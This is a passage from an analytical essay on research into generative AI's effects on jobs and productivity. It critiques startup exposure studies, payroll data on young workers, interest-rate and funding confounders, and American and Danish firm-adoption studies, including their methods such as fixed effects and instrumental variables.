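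This is the source of the paper's headline figure of 8 percent, which applies to a startup with full exposure, meaning that AI could do every task of every employee. Hardly any startup comes close, since the average score is 31 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Yet UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, a summary from the business school where three of the researchers work, attributes the 8 percent to the "most exposed" startups. At the average score, the implied fall is 2.4 percent, or about a quarter of one job at a company of 11. (The paper gives 3.1 percent for the median startup, using a median score of 40.5 percent that doesn't match its own summary statistics.) When the researchers split the startups at the median score, headcount in the more exposed half fell by 0.6 percent relative to the other half, and that estimate isn't significant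 at the 5 percent level.

Other results suggest faster growth with fewer people. For a fully exposed startup, contributions to its code on GitHub, a site where developers store and share software, rose by 64 percent. Its chance of ranking in the top fifth for sales, or for sales per employee, rose by 20 to 25 percent. It was 21 percent more likely to receive venture funding and raised about 50 percent more in total. The researchers could match only 20 percent of startups to code data and 45 percent to sales data, so those results cover only the matched startups.

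A funding shortage alone doesn't fit this combination. If exposed startups were cutting staff because investors had stopped backing them, they should have raised less money, not more. The AI boom is a better rival explanation for the fundraising, since startups with many developers could most easily become AI companies. When Gupta and colleagues dropped every startup whose description mentioned generative AI, the fall in employment shrank only from 7.5 to 5.7 percent. That test covers only employment, so investors' enthusiasm for AI could still explain some of the extra fundraising.

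The details of the job losses are harder to interpret. Headcount fell by 19 percent at fully exposed startups whose founders had computer science degrees, but by only 3 to 5 percent at those with non-technical founders. This favours AI as the cause, since people who can program would be quicker to put a language model to work. However, headcount fell most steeply at firms up to five years old and did not fall on average at firms older than 25 years. The researchers think young firms adjust their staffing more readily, but young firms also depend more on outside money, so a credit squeeze could produce the same pattern.

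The decline also began suspiciously soon, in the first quarter after ChatGPT's release, and came from people leaving, while hiring hardly changed. It would be surprising if thousands of tiny companies had replaced contractors with ChatGPT by February 2023, even though any one of them could do so as soon as its founder discovered it.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known exposure study tracks workers rather than firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from the payroll processor ADP, covering millions of Americans, to follow employment by age and by occupations' exposure to generative AI. The August 2026 version, with data through June 2026, finds no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, up from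 a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers give the two changes behind that number. From November 2022, young workers' employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

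Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in jobs that AI can't do. If demand for care workers, or something else unrelated to AI, caused that growth, then AI didn't cause all of the 19 percent.

The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite at startups. Both findings could be true, since startups and ADP's larger clients manage staff differently, but the two studies support each other less than their headlines suggest.

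Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, attribute these patterns to interest rates instead. Both are economists at Google, which has a commercial reason to prefer that explanation, but their evidence should be taken seriously. Job postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, as rates began to rise, and were already falling before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before businesses could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with security assurances for companies.

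They also explain why a general hiring freeze would appear to affect only young workers. Imagine an occupation with equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65, where nobody is hired or fired for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, as they would in a general hiring freeze.

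The ageing effect explains why the young lose more than the old within an occupation. Young people in exposed occupations also lose more than young people elsewhere, and Iscenko and Curto Millet can explain this without AI only if hiring slowed more in exposed occupations for other reasons. They note that about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth, and argue that these sectors are especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

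### Telling AI apart from interest rates and funding

Researchers have several ways of testing such explanations, and each removes some confounders while leaving others.

**Industry-by-month fixed effects** compare firms only with others in the same industry in the same month. If rising rates hurt all payments software companies equally, the comparison removes that effect. Gupta and colleagues use quarters instead of months, with 686 industry categories, so the general slump in technology can't explain their result. Differences within an industry remain, such as one payments startup having money in the bank while its rival has none. The controls also remove real effects of AI that reach a whole industry, for instance when AI leads every firm to cut its prices.

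With firm-by-month fixed effects, researchers compare occupations within one employer in the same month. This removes the effect of a funding round, a new chief executive or a fall in sales, as long as it affects the firm's occupations equally. Using these controls, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the decline in employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations became notable only in 2024, and they estimated it at about 16 percent by October 2025. They accept that other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall. This concedes much of the timing argument, but 2024 is also a more plausible start date for an effect of AI.

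That estimate is now less certain. After improving how they process the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that results with controls for firms' overall hiring still point in the same direction but depend more on how they set up the regression. They now describe their findings as descriptive, not causal.

Even a stable estimate would not account for shocks that hit one occupation within a firm. A company short of cash may cancel new software projects but keep its technicians, and the tax change specifically made developers more expensive. The gap still persists without technology firms and computer occupations, which is good evidence that neither the tax rule nor pandemic over-hiring in technology explains all of it.

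These controls have a more basic drawback for studying firm growth, because they remove that growth from the comparison. Suppose Larch goes from 10 young developers and 10 young technicians to 12 developers and 15 technicians. Its employment of developers has fallen by 20 percent relative to technicians, although it employs more of both. A study with this design can find that AI shifts jobs between occupations whether firms are growing, shrinking or staying the same size.

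Researchers can use **placebo dates** to test whether the same "effect" appears when AI couldn't have caused it. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for exposed occupations also dropped more sharply in the hiring slowdown of early 2020, so these occupations can suffer more in a downturn even without generative AI. But the pandemic downturn was unusual, and this doesn't prove that interest rates also hit them harder in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that by November 2022 young workers in exposed occupations were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later decline is more than a return to normal. They also acknowledge that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used.

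Gupta and colleagues also have a useful placebo period, the months before ChatGPT appeared. Interest rates had climbed to nearly 4 percent by the end of that period, yet headcount at exposed startups hadn't diverged from headcount at others. If higher rates caused the later divergence, they did so with a delay. That is possible, because a startup that raised money in early 2022 might not have run short until 2023.

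Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation more directly. They compared each occupation's AI exposure with earlier estimates, by Zens and colleagues, of how strongly its employment responds to monetary policy. The more exposed occupations were on average less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. Young workers in the most exposed occupations also did worse than average, both among rate-sensitive occupations and among the rest.

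Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same work by Zens and colleagues to argue the opposite, because it found that monetary policy affects workers in easily automated jobs most. The two readings are compatible if the jobs that were easy to automate in the past were mostly routine, while generative AI can do a good deal of professional work. The test is still limited because the rate data use broader occupational groups than the AI scores and don't separate young workers from older ones, who may respond to rates differently.

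Timing is probably the best argument against interest rates as the only explanation. The gap grew from 15 to 19 percent between mid-2025 and mid-2026, well after rates had peaked. Venture funding is harder to rule out this way, because funding for companies outside AI never recovered.

The employment gap has other weaknesses unrelated to interest rates. It shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, mainly because of differences in the education, health care and public administration sectors.

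**Comparisons across countries** could help separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, because ChatGPT reached most rich countries at once while interest rates followed different paths. SIEPR notes that researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young exposed workers in Britain. But the Bank of England also raised rates above 5 percent, so either AI or higher rates could explain the British results. Japan would be a better test, since its central bank kept its main rate below zero until March 2024. Differences in language, labour law and the speed of adoption would still complicate the comparison, and a handful of countries provides very few independent cases. Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which workplaces had adopted AI, and those workplaces did not account for the fall in junior jobs.

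**Matching on funding history** pairs an adopter with a non-adopter that raised a similar amount at a similar time. A cruder method excludes venture-backed firms altogether. When Gupta and colleagues excluded every startup that had venture funding before ChatGPT, the estimated fall in employment changed from 7.5 percent to 8.0 percent. This removed only a tenth of their observations, so most of the startups had no venture funding to lose. A funding downturn could still have hurt them if their customers were venture-backed, or if they had been counting on a first round that they then couldn't raise.

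Funding records also can't show how likely a company was to raise more money. Two startups with identical seed rounds in 2025 had different prospects if only one of them sold AI. Among companies that raised their first venture round in 2025, 12.1 percent of those in AI had raised a second by mid-2026, compared with 6.9 percent of the others, according to PitchBook-NVCA.

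## Do firms that adopt generative AI hire more people or fewer?

Three 2026 studies of employment at firms that adopted AI had conflicting results. American firms that spent heavily on generative AI had about 10 percent more employees afterwards than similar firms that hadn't yet adopted it. Employment at Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 had fallen 11 percent below its earlier growth path by late 2025, relative to firms without AI. Employment at Danish workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots changed no more than it did elsewhere.

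The findings conflict mainly for small firms. Total employment hardly changed at larger Danish adopters or at American firms that spent little on AI, which fits the finding for Danish workplaces. Among small firms, employment rose a lot in one country and fell a lot in the other. These changes can't both be the general effect of AI, and each has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve AI.

### American firms that pay for AI

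Kharazian and colleagues matched the payment records of 21,559 firms with workforce data from January 2021 to February 2026. Two of the three researchers work for Ramp, which sells spending software and supplied the payment records. The third works for Revelio Labs, which supplied the workforce data. Ramp benefits when its customers grow and spend more. In *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, a letter announcing the results, Ramp's lead economist tells business owners who have seen no gains from AI to "keep at it".

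A firm counts as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it paid AI vendors at least $100 a month. The vendors sell chatbots, coding agents, image generators and computing services for running models, so the study measures generative AI adoption fairly closely. Headcount comes from public online profiles, which Revelio weights to correct for groups less likely to have them.

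The researchers divided adopters by how much they spent relative to their size:

intensity = average monthly AI spending in the first three months ÷ employees in the month before adoption

They called the top third high-intensity and the rest low-intensity, then compared each group with firms that would later join that group but hadn't adopted yet.

| | Never adopted | Low intensity | High intensity |
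|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of employees | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median headcount growth over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | none | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Estimated effect on headcount | | −0.6% | +10.2% |
| 95 percent confidence interval | | −3.7% to +2.6% | +5.5% to +15.0% |

The 10.2 percent gain applies only to the high-intensity group, which is less than a third of adopters. Ramp's letter attributes the gain to adopters as a whole, although it adds that high-intensity firms account for all of it. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* also gives 10 percent at one point as the result for firms adopting AI. Averaging the two groups by number of firms gives a gain of about 2.5 percent, which is small enough to be due to chance. An average weighted by employees is practically zero, because high-intensity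 firms are small and employ only about 5 percent of adopters' staff.

The 10.2 percent figure is an average over all the months from adoption to month 24, not the gain after two years. High-intensity adopters were 2 percent larger than the comparison firms after three months, 7 percent after six, 21 percent after twelve, 32 percent after eighteen and 57 percent after twenty-four. If every month counted equally, the average would be about 21 percent. The published figure is lower, probably because many more firms have reached their third month than their twentieth.

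Kharazian and colleagues suggest that the gap widens because firms need 6 to 12 months to learn to use the tools well enough to expand. The latest estimates come from few firms and are very uncertain. They are also hard to believe as effects of AI, because the extra salaries would far exceed what the firms initially spend on it. A firm with the high-intensity group's average size, spending and pay has 27 employees and initially spends about $11,000 a year on AI. A 10 percent larger staff would mean 2.7 more people, whose salaries come to about $340,000 a year. A 57 percent larger staff would mean 15 more people and $1.9 million in salaries. AI spending does rise after the first few months, and a cheap tool could open up a valuable line of business. But buying AI may just be one of the things young companies do when they expand.

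The kinds of jobs added aren't specific evidence of an AI effect either. High-intensity adopters had 10 percent more sales staff, 8 percent more administrators, 7 percent more engineers and 6 percent more customer service staff. The researchers found no strong link between how exposed a job seems to be to AI and whether its numbers rose or fell. A company that had just raised money and was hiring in every department would show much the same pattern.

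By sector, the gain is statistically significant only in information, which includes software and media companies. High-intensity adopters in that sector grew by 13.4 percent relative to later adopters, with no significant gap between the two groups in the months before adoption. Across all sectors, high-intensity adopters showed a significant gap in 3 of the 11 months before adoption. The information result is the cleanest in the study, but its confidence interval runs from about 1 to 27 percent.

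Headcount also leaves out most freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used Ramp's payment records to study firms that had relied heavily on online freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT. These firms later cut their marketplace spending and adopted AI more intensively than other firms, spending about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelancers. A firm could therefore add employees while buying less freelance labour, and a study of headcount would record only the increase.

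### Danish firms compared with their own past

In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), researchers at Denmark's central bank, reported a fall in employment, whereas Kharazian and colleagues found a rise. Bonin and colleagues measured adoption with an official survey of firms' technology use, and employment with a register of every wage payment in the country. Statistics Denmark kept asking firms about AI after the European Union's statistical office dropped its questions in 2022, so the researchers could identify the firms that first reported using AI in 2023.

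The survey covers all kinds of AI, but many of the firms that adopted it between 2023 and 2025 probably started with generative AI. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15 percent to 43 percent over that period, almost entirely because of tools that generate text and code.

Adopters were larger than other firms and employed more people in occupations exposed to AI. The researchers therefore measured each firm against its own 2021–2022 trend and compared adopters with firms in the same industry and month that reported no AI use.

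Adopters were about 6 percent below trend after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025, relative to the other firms. The whole difference came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, which were about 15 percent below trend. Larger adopters stayed close to trend.

A firm can fall below its trend and still grow. If Larch, the invented software company, had 100 employees at the start of 2023 and had been growing by 12 percent a year, its trend would predict 140 employees three years later. At 15 percent below trend, it would have 119. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a set of slides on an earlier version of the study, reports that employment grew at both adopters and non-adopters.

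Employment at adopters fell behind because they hired fewer people, not because they lost more existing staff. The number of employees with less than two years at the firm was about 24 percent below trend. Wages didn't change. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment at adopters was 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations. Larger adopters also moved towards less exposed occupations, even though their total headcount stayed on trend.

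The best evidence in the study that AI played a part is that the employment shortfall was concentrated in exposed occupations, because a general slowdown at these firms should have affected other jobs too. Relative to those other jobs, employment in exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower (0.75 ÷ 0.93 = 0.81). But the 7 percent shortfall in less exposed jobs suggests that something besides direct replacement by AI was slowing these firms down.

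Bonin and colleagues say they don't claim that AI caused the gap. A firm's AI use and hiring may both result from a wider strategy, such as a decision to stay small and raise profits. The central bank made a stronger claim in public. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) quotes Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, as saying, "The transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark."

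In the earlier version, the estimated fall was about 8 percent over two years, rather than 6. When the researchers reweighted the non-adopters to resemble adopters in size, wage bill, hours and average wage, the estimate grew to about 14 percent, so the gap doesn't arise merely because adopters were bigger or paid better. They also found a similar pattern when they gave larger firms more weight. That is hard to reconcile with the later finding that large adopters stayed on trend, unless the weighted estimate was much smaller or came from mid-sized firms.

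The size of the gap also depends on what happened at the comparison firms. The bank found no clear effect on total Danish employment, and Krogstrup suggested that people whom adopters would otherwise have hired had found work elsewhere. Suppose an adopter and a non-adopter each expect to have 100 employees, but AI leads the adopter to hire five fewer. If the non-adopter hires those five people instead, it has 105 employees and the adopter has 95. Comparing the two firms would then show a gap of 10, although AI removed only five jobs at the adopter and none overall. The same problem could inflate the American estimate if adopters expanded by hiring people away from firms that had not yet adopted AI.

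### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers, not managers, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, roughly a fifth of those invited, responded in late 2024. The researchers linked the answers to monthly wage records up to December 2024.

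The study counted a workplace as an adopter if its workers said their employer encouraged them to use AI chatbots. About 43 percent of workers said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21 percent said it allowed them without encouraging them, and 6 percent said it banned them. The researchers compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

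Humlum and Vestergaard found that total hours worked followed the same course at both groups of employers, and their estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent. They also found no difference in job creation, job losses, or the hours of people who had worked there before ChatGPT's release. The results were the same when employers went further and provided both training and a company chatbot.

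Selection is probably a smaller problem here than in the other two studies. The firm characteristics the researchers could measure explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement to use chatbots within an occupation. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot costs very little, so a firm can do it without a recent funding round. But a manager's attitude to chatbots may be correlated with business plans that don't appear in any register.

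The larger weakness is that encouragement had only a limited effect on workers' behaviour. At workplaces with no chatbot policy, company tool or training, 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers encouraged use but did nothing more, 76 percent had used one and 18 percent used one daily, a difference of 11 daily users per 100 workers. If a chatbot saved each of those 11 workers 15 percent of their hours and the employer cut those hours, total hours would fall by less than 2 percent, which the study couldn't distinguish from no effect.

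The timing also makes an effect harder to find. The survey recorded employers' policies in late 2024, but the researchers measured changes from November 2022. Many employers at first restricted ChatGPT because they worried about confidential data and wrong answers, so some of the workplaces that encouraged chatbots in late 2024 had little time to change their hiring.

Humlum and Vestergaard considered whether AI had affected employment at non-adopters too, since a comparison between adopters and non-adopters would then miss some or all of the effect. Firms might stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, whether or not they have adopted it. But the 11 occupations' combined share of hours worked in Denmark stayed at about 20 percent, so a large hiring freeze across all of them is unlikely.

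### How much of the conflict comes from studying different firms?

| | Kharazian and colleagues | Bonin and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | Firms paying for AI three months running | Firms first reporting AI use in 2023 | Workplaces encouraging chatbots in late 2024 |
| Comparison | Later adopters with similar spending per employee | Firms without AI, each against its own trend | Workplaces not encouraging chatbots |
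| Employment data | Public online profiles | Wage register | Wage register |
| End of data | February 2026 | Late 2025 | December 2024 |
| Effect on employment | +10% at high spenders, none at low spenders | −11% overall, −15% at small firms | None; effects above 2% ruled out |

The two studies disagree even though both are Danish and use the same kind of wage records. Timing explains a little of the disagreement, since Bonin and colleagues have almost a year more data and the gap they found grew during that time. But the gap had already reached about 6 percent after two years, well beyond the 2 percent upper limit of Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates for the end of 2024.

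Their definitions probably matter more. Bonin and colleagues compare firms that started early with firms that report no AI at all. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison workplaces include many where people use chatbots without being encouraged to, so the difference in AI use is smaller. Humlum and Vestergaard also analyse the data by survey respondent, which would give large workplaces more influence, and Bonin and colleagues found no overall decline at large firms.

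Job protection probably doesn't explain the difference between the Danish and US results, because Humlum and Vestergaard describe hiring and firing costs in the two countries as similar. The mix of firms is a better explanation. The average firm in the Danish central bank's sample had about 60 employees and was 22 years old. Ramp's high-intensity adopters averaged 27 employees, and nearly two thirds were in information, finance, or professional and technical services.

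How much firms spend on AI also matters. A Danish firm that reported using generative AI in a 2023 survey may have been paying for only a few chatbot subscriptions, which would make it more like Ramp's low-intensity adopters than its high-intensity ones. The estimate for low-intensity adopters is −0.6 percent. The gap between that and −11 percent is about 10 points, half of what the headline figures imply. Nobody has measured how much the Danish adopters spent, so this comparison is only a guess.

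Outside the information sector, the American data are too imprecise to contradict the Danish results. For high-intensity adopters in industry, trade and logistics, the estimated effect is close to zero, with a confidence interval of about −9 to +8 percent, which is wide enough to include a fall of 6 percent but not one of 15 percent.

The quality of the employment data probably accounts for less. Online profiles can be out of date, especially when people delay reporting a job loss, which could hide recent losses in the American figures. Wage registers don't have this problem, and they are also more informative than annual accounts. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with the same firms' annual accounts, the confidence bands ran from about −8 to +5 percent, which includes both no effect and the 6 percent fall after two years.

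### Do firms buy AI because they are about to expand?

Kharazian and colleagues compare firms that adopt AI with firms that adopt it later. This comparison is biased if firms buy AI just as they start to expand, and the bias can grow over time.

Suppose AI has no effect on hiring. Every startup stays the same size until it raises money, buys AI that month, and then grows by 20 percent a year. Early and late adopters look identical before adoption because neither group is growing. The early adopters are 20 percent larger than the firms that haven't adopted after one year and 44 percent larger after two, because the firms that haven't adopted haven't raised money either and so haven't grown. The study would show parallel trends before adoption and a steadily growing apparent gain afterwards.

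Real startups don't all behave this way, but the example shows that a widening gap is weak evidence of learning. The example also fits Ramp's customer base. According to Ramp's letter, who funded a company is a better guide to whether it uses AI than its sector is. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* also notes that many of the firms in the study are startups or venture-backed companies that need to grow.

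When Kharazian and colleagues used never-adopters for comparison, low-intensity adopters appeared to gain 6.5 percent. Comparing them with later adopters removed the whole gain, which suggests that it came from selection. For high-intensity adopters, the estimated gain fell only from 12.6 to 10.2 percent. Either AI had a larger effect on those firms, or comparing them with later adopters didn't remove the differences in when they expanded. Matching firms on the dates of their funding rounds, which the main estimates don't account for, could help decide between these explanations.

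In Denmark the same problem could have the opposite effect. An owner who has already decided to stop hiring may buy AI to cope with the work. The firm's employment would then fall below its earlier trend because of a decision made before it bought the AI.

### Does spending per employee pick out heavy users or small firms?

Kharazian and colleagues argue that AI is a more likely cause because the firms spending most per employee gained most. But this measure of intensity also depends on firm size, because a firm has to spend at least $100 a month to count as an adopter. That minimum is $20 per employee for a firm of five, the smallest in the study, and 50 cents for a firm of 200. Any adopter with fewer than 36 employees therefore spends more per employee than the low-intensity average of $2.78.

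The high-intensity group therefore contains many small firms, and small firms that buy business software and AI are often young companies with ambitious plans. Comparing them with later high-intensity adopters keeps firm sizes more similar, so this sorting by size doesn't create a false gain on its own. But the sorting does weaken the argument that more AI leads to more hiring, because the high- and low-intensity groups differ in much more than their use of AI.

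Growth can also raise measured intensity directly, because the formula divides spending after adoption by headcount before adoption. If Larch has 100 employees and pays $30 a month for each of them, its intensity is $30. If it hires quickly and averages 115 employees over the first three months, it pays for 115 subscriptions and its intensity rises to $34.50, although nobody uses AI more heavily. This effect is probably small, since high-intensity adopters had gained only 2 percent in headcount by the third month. The effect would be larger if firms bought subscriptions ahead of planned hiring.

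The researchers chose AI spending per employee over total AI spending, AI's share of all spending and the number of vendors, partly because it was closely related to the use of coding agents and other advanced products. That is a sensible reason, but the paper gives headcount results only for this measure. Separate results for firms of similar size would show whether higher spending was still associated with more hiring.

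### Were 2021 and 2022 normal years?

The Danish estimate depends on how well growth in 2021 and 2022 predicts growth afterwards. Those were years of recovery from the pandemic, when many firms grew unusually fast.

A gap close to the 11 percent that Bonin and colleagues found could appear even if AI had no effect. If adopters grew by 8 percent a year in 2021 and 2022 and other firms by 5 percent, and both slowed to 3 percent a year from 2023, adopters would fall another 5 points below their earlier trend each year and other firms another 2 points. After three years, the gap would be about 9 points. A 3-point difference in earlier growth isn't far-fetched, since the American adopters had been growing 4.4 points faster than never-adopters.

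Bonin and colleagues report that adopters and non-adopters followed their trends almost identically before 2023. This is almost guaranteed for the years used to fit the trends, because a line fitted to a firm's employment figures runs through the middle of them, so it doesn't show that the trends were good forecasts. Comparing firms within detailed industries is a better safeguard because it removes any recovery that a whole industry shared.

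The earlier slides describe monthly data going back to 2018 and a trend fitted to the period before 2023. If the researchers included those earlier years in the trend, the fall they found didn't depend only on the recovery. A placebo date would test this directly by showing whether the same firms also fell behind a trend fitted to two earlier years.

The gap's steady growth isn't conclusive, because a faulty trend would also produce a gap that widens in a straight line. In that case, a gap of 6 percent after two years would reach nearly 9 percent by late 2025, but the actual figure was 11 percent. Better AI tools might explain the extra 2 points, but a difference that small could also be chance.

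The choice of benchmark can even reverse the sign of an estimate. Suppose adopters' employment growth slows from 10 to 7 percent a year after adoption, while other firms grow by 5 percent throughout. Adopters still grow 2 points faster than other firms, which suggests that AI adds jobs. But they grow 3 points slower than they did before adoption, which suggests that AI removes jobs. Kharazian and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing adopters with firms that had grown at similar rates before adoption. Applying each team's method to the other's firms would show how much of the transatlantic disagreement comes from the benchmark.

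Comparing AI adopters with non-adopters will get harder in Denmark, where 59 percent of firms now use AI, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026). Bonin and colleagues already consider firms that still didn't use AI in 2025 too unusual to be a credible comparison for new adopters, and their own estimate for late 2025 also relies on firms without AI.

### Junior jobs

The studies disagree about junior staff as well. Kharazian and colleagues found that entry-level headcount rose by 12 percent at high-intensity adopters. The entry-level share of all jobs rose by 1.15 percentage points at those firms and fell by half a point at low-intensity adopters. Bonin and colleagues found that the Danish shortfall was largest among young, university-educated workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in the share of early-career workers at workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

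In the American study, "entry-level" means the two lowest of Revelio's seven seniority levels, which account for 42 percent of adopters' employees and half of never-adopters'. A receptionist with 20 years' experience could be entry-level by this definition. In Humlum and Vestergaard's data, by contrast, early-career workers are only about 8 percent of employment. The American result is therefore mostly about junior positions, and little can be inferred from it about recent graduates. The average high-intensity adopter had about ten entry-level employees, so a 12 percent rise is roughly one more person. Ramp suggests in its letter that these firms want young people who are good with AI, but the paper has no data on applicants' AI skills.

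Humlum and Vestergaard provide the most direct evidence on whether adopters caused the wider fall in junior jobs. Early-career employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations after ChatGPT's release, much as the American payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for 22- to 25-year-olds. Across the occupations Humlum and Vestergaard studied, the early-career share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Their estimates allow for a fall of at most a third of a point at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and about 43 percent of workplaces did:

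0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

Employers encouraging staff to use chatbots can therefore account for at most about a quarter of the decline. The calculation leaves out any effect of staff using chatbots without encouragement, and any graduate jobs that employers cut because they expected AI to improve. It also stops in December 2024, before coding agents came into wide use.

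## Does adoption raise sales and productivity?

Most studies of sales and productivity find that firms gain from AI, but the gains range from 4 percent more output per worker at European firms to 51.6 percent more sales at small online shops in China. The Chinese study measures generative AI alone, but the European one and several others also include older machine learning. Some of the data end before ChatGPT's release.

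Several of the researchers use an instrumental variable, a factor that changes whether a firm adopts AI but affects its results only through adoption. Comparing adopters with later adopters can't remove the bias from events such as a funding round in the month a firm adopts, but a good instrument can. The method can also make a small bias much larger if the instrument is poorly chosen.

### AI investment before ChatGPT

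Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, 2024) used résumés to measure the share of AI specialists in the workforces of listed American firms from 2010 to 2018. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share was associated with 19.5 percent more sales, 18.1 percent more employees and a 22.3 percent higher market value over the eight years.

Sales and staff grew almost equally, so sales per worker hardly changed. Total factor productivity hardly changed either. The firms grew by developing more products, which showed up in their trademarks and patents. The growth took two or three years to appear and was much stronger at firms that were already large.

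These companies were building their own AI systems, not buying subscriptions, but the study introduced an instrument that later researchers have borrowed.

### How an instrumental variable works

In the 2010s few people knew how to build AI systems, and many of them came from a small number of universities. Firms that had long recruited from those universities could hire AI specialists more easily. Babina and colleagues used these recruiting links as their instrument.

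A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows the method. Say that 40 percent of the firms with such links adopt AI, compared with 20 percent of other firms, and that sales grow by 7 percent at the linked firms and 5 percent at the others. The estimated effect of AI is

(7 − 5) ÷ (0.40 − 0.20) = 10 percentage points

The links changed the adoption decision of only 20 firms in every 100. If the links affected sales only through adoption, those 20 firms must have gained an average of 10 points to raise the average for all 100 by 2 points. The calculation compares linked firms with the rest, not adopters with non-adopters, so it doesn't matter if adopters are more ambitious, as long as linked firms aren't more ambitious than the rest.

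The instrument has to satisfy two conditions. The first is relevance, which means that it changes adoption. Researchers can check this in the data. If the links raised adoption only from 20 to 22 percent, the same 2-point difference in sales growth would imply that adoption raises sales growth by an implausible 100 points, and small chance differences in sales would change the estimate a lot.

Exclusion means that the instrument affects the outcome only through adoption. Perhaps graduates of these universities are good at their jobs and add 1 point to sales growth whether or not their employer uses AI. The general rule is

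estimate = true effect + direct effect ÷ difference in adoption

so a direct effect of 1 point adds 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 points to the estimate, and the true effect is only 5.

No test can rule out every other route by which the instrument might affect the outcome, so researchers have to argue for exclusion. Babina and colleagues point out that businesses had little interest in AI in 2010, so firms hadn't formed links with universities in order to hire AI staff. Firms with stronger links hadn't been growing faster before then. The universities' overall rankings and general strength in computer science don't explain the results either.

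Even a valid instrument measures the effect only at firms that adopt because of it. In the example, 20 of every 100 linked firms would have adopted anyway, 60 don't adopt, and 20 adopt because of the links. If the links don't discourage any firm from adopting AI, the 10 points are the average gain for that last group. Economists call this gain a local average treatment effect. If Larch, the invented software company, would have adopted AI with or without the links, the estimate doesn't cover firms like it, which might gain far more or nothing at all.

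### The same instrument applied to patents

An instrument that satisfies the exclusion restriction for sales may violate it for another outcome. Acharya, Shao and Xu's study of 518 listed American adopters uses the same university links to study patents. According to their 2026 slides in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, the products counted as AI include TensorFlow, scikit-learn and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning. These are tools for building machine-learning models, not chatbots.

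After installing them, firms filed more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. The firms also spent more on research and development, while their spending on buildings and equipment didn't change significantly. Their total factor productivity, calculated from value added, rose by about 8.9 percent relative to non-adopters.

Acharya and colleagues report that the patent results hold when they use the instrument. But people trained at leading AI universities are also likely to be good inventors, and might raise a firm's patenting even if the firm never installed TensorFlow. The researchers say that the links bring "AI-related knowledge spillovers", which they treat as a reason to adopt AI, but such knowledge could also lead to patents directly. They control for links to the ten top universities, which removes some of this problem but not the part specific to AI expertise.

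The 8.9 percent figure is also hard to interpret because productivity fell at the non-adopters. If they lost business to adopters, the gap between the two groups is larger than the adopters' gain. If they declined for an unrelated reason, they are a poor guide to how adopters would have done without AI.

### European firms and their American counterparts

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI raises labour productivity by 4 percent at firms in the European Union, without reducing employment in the short run. The paper combines company accounts with the European Investment Bank's annual survey of about 12,000 EU firms and 800 American ones.

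The survey identifies adopters by asking about "big data analytics and AI technologies". A supermarket that analyses loyalty-card purchases with conventional software could reasonably say yes, so the 4 percent isn't an estimate for generative AI. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) also found a correlation between AI adoption and higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation, but it doesn't show that adoption caused the difference. The paper comes from Eurochambres, an association of chambers of commerce that promotes AI adoption.

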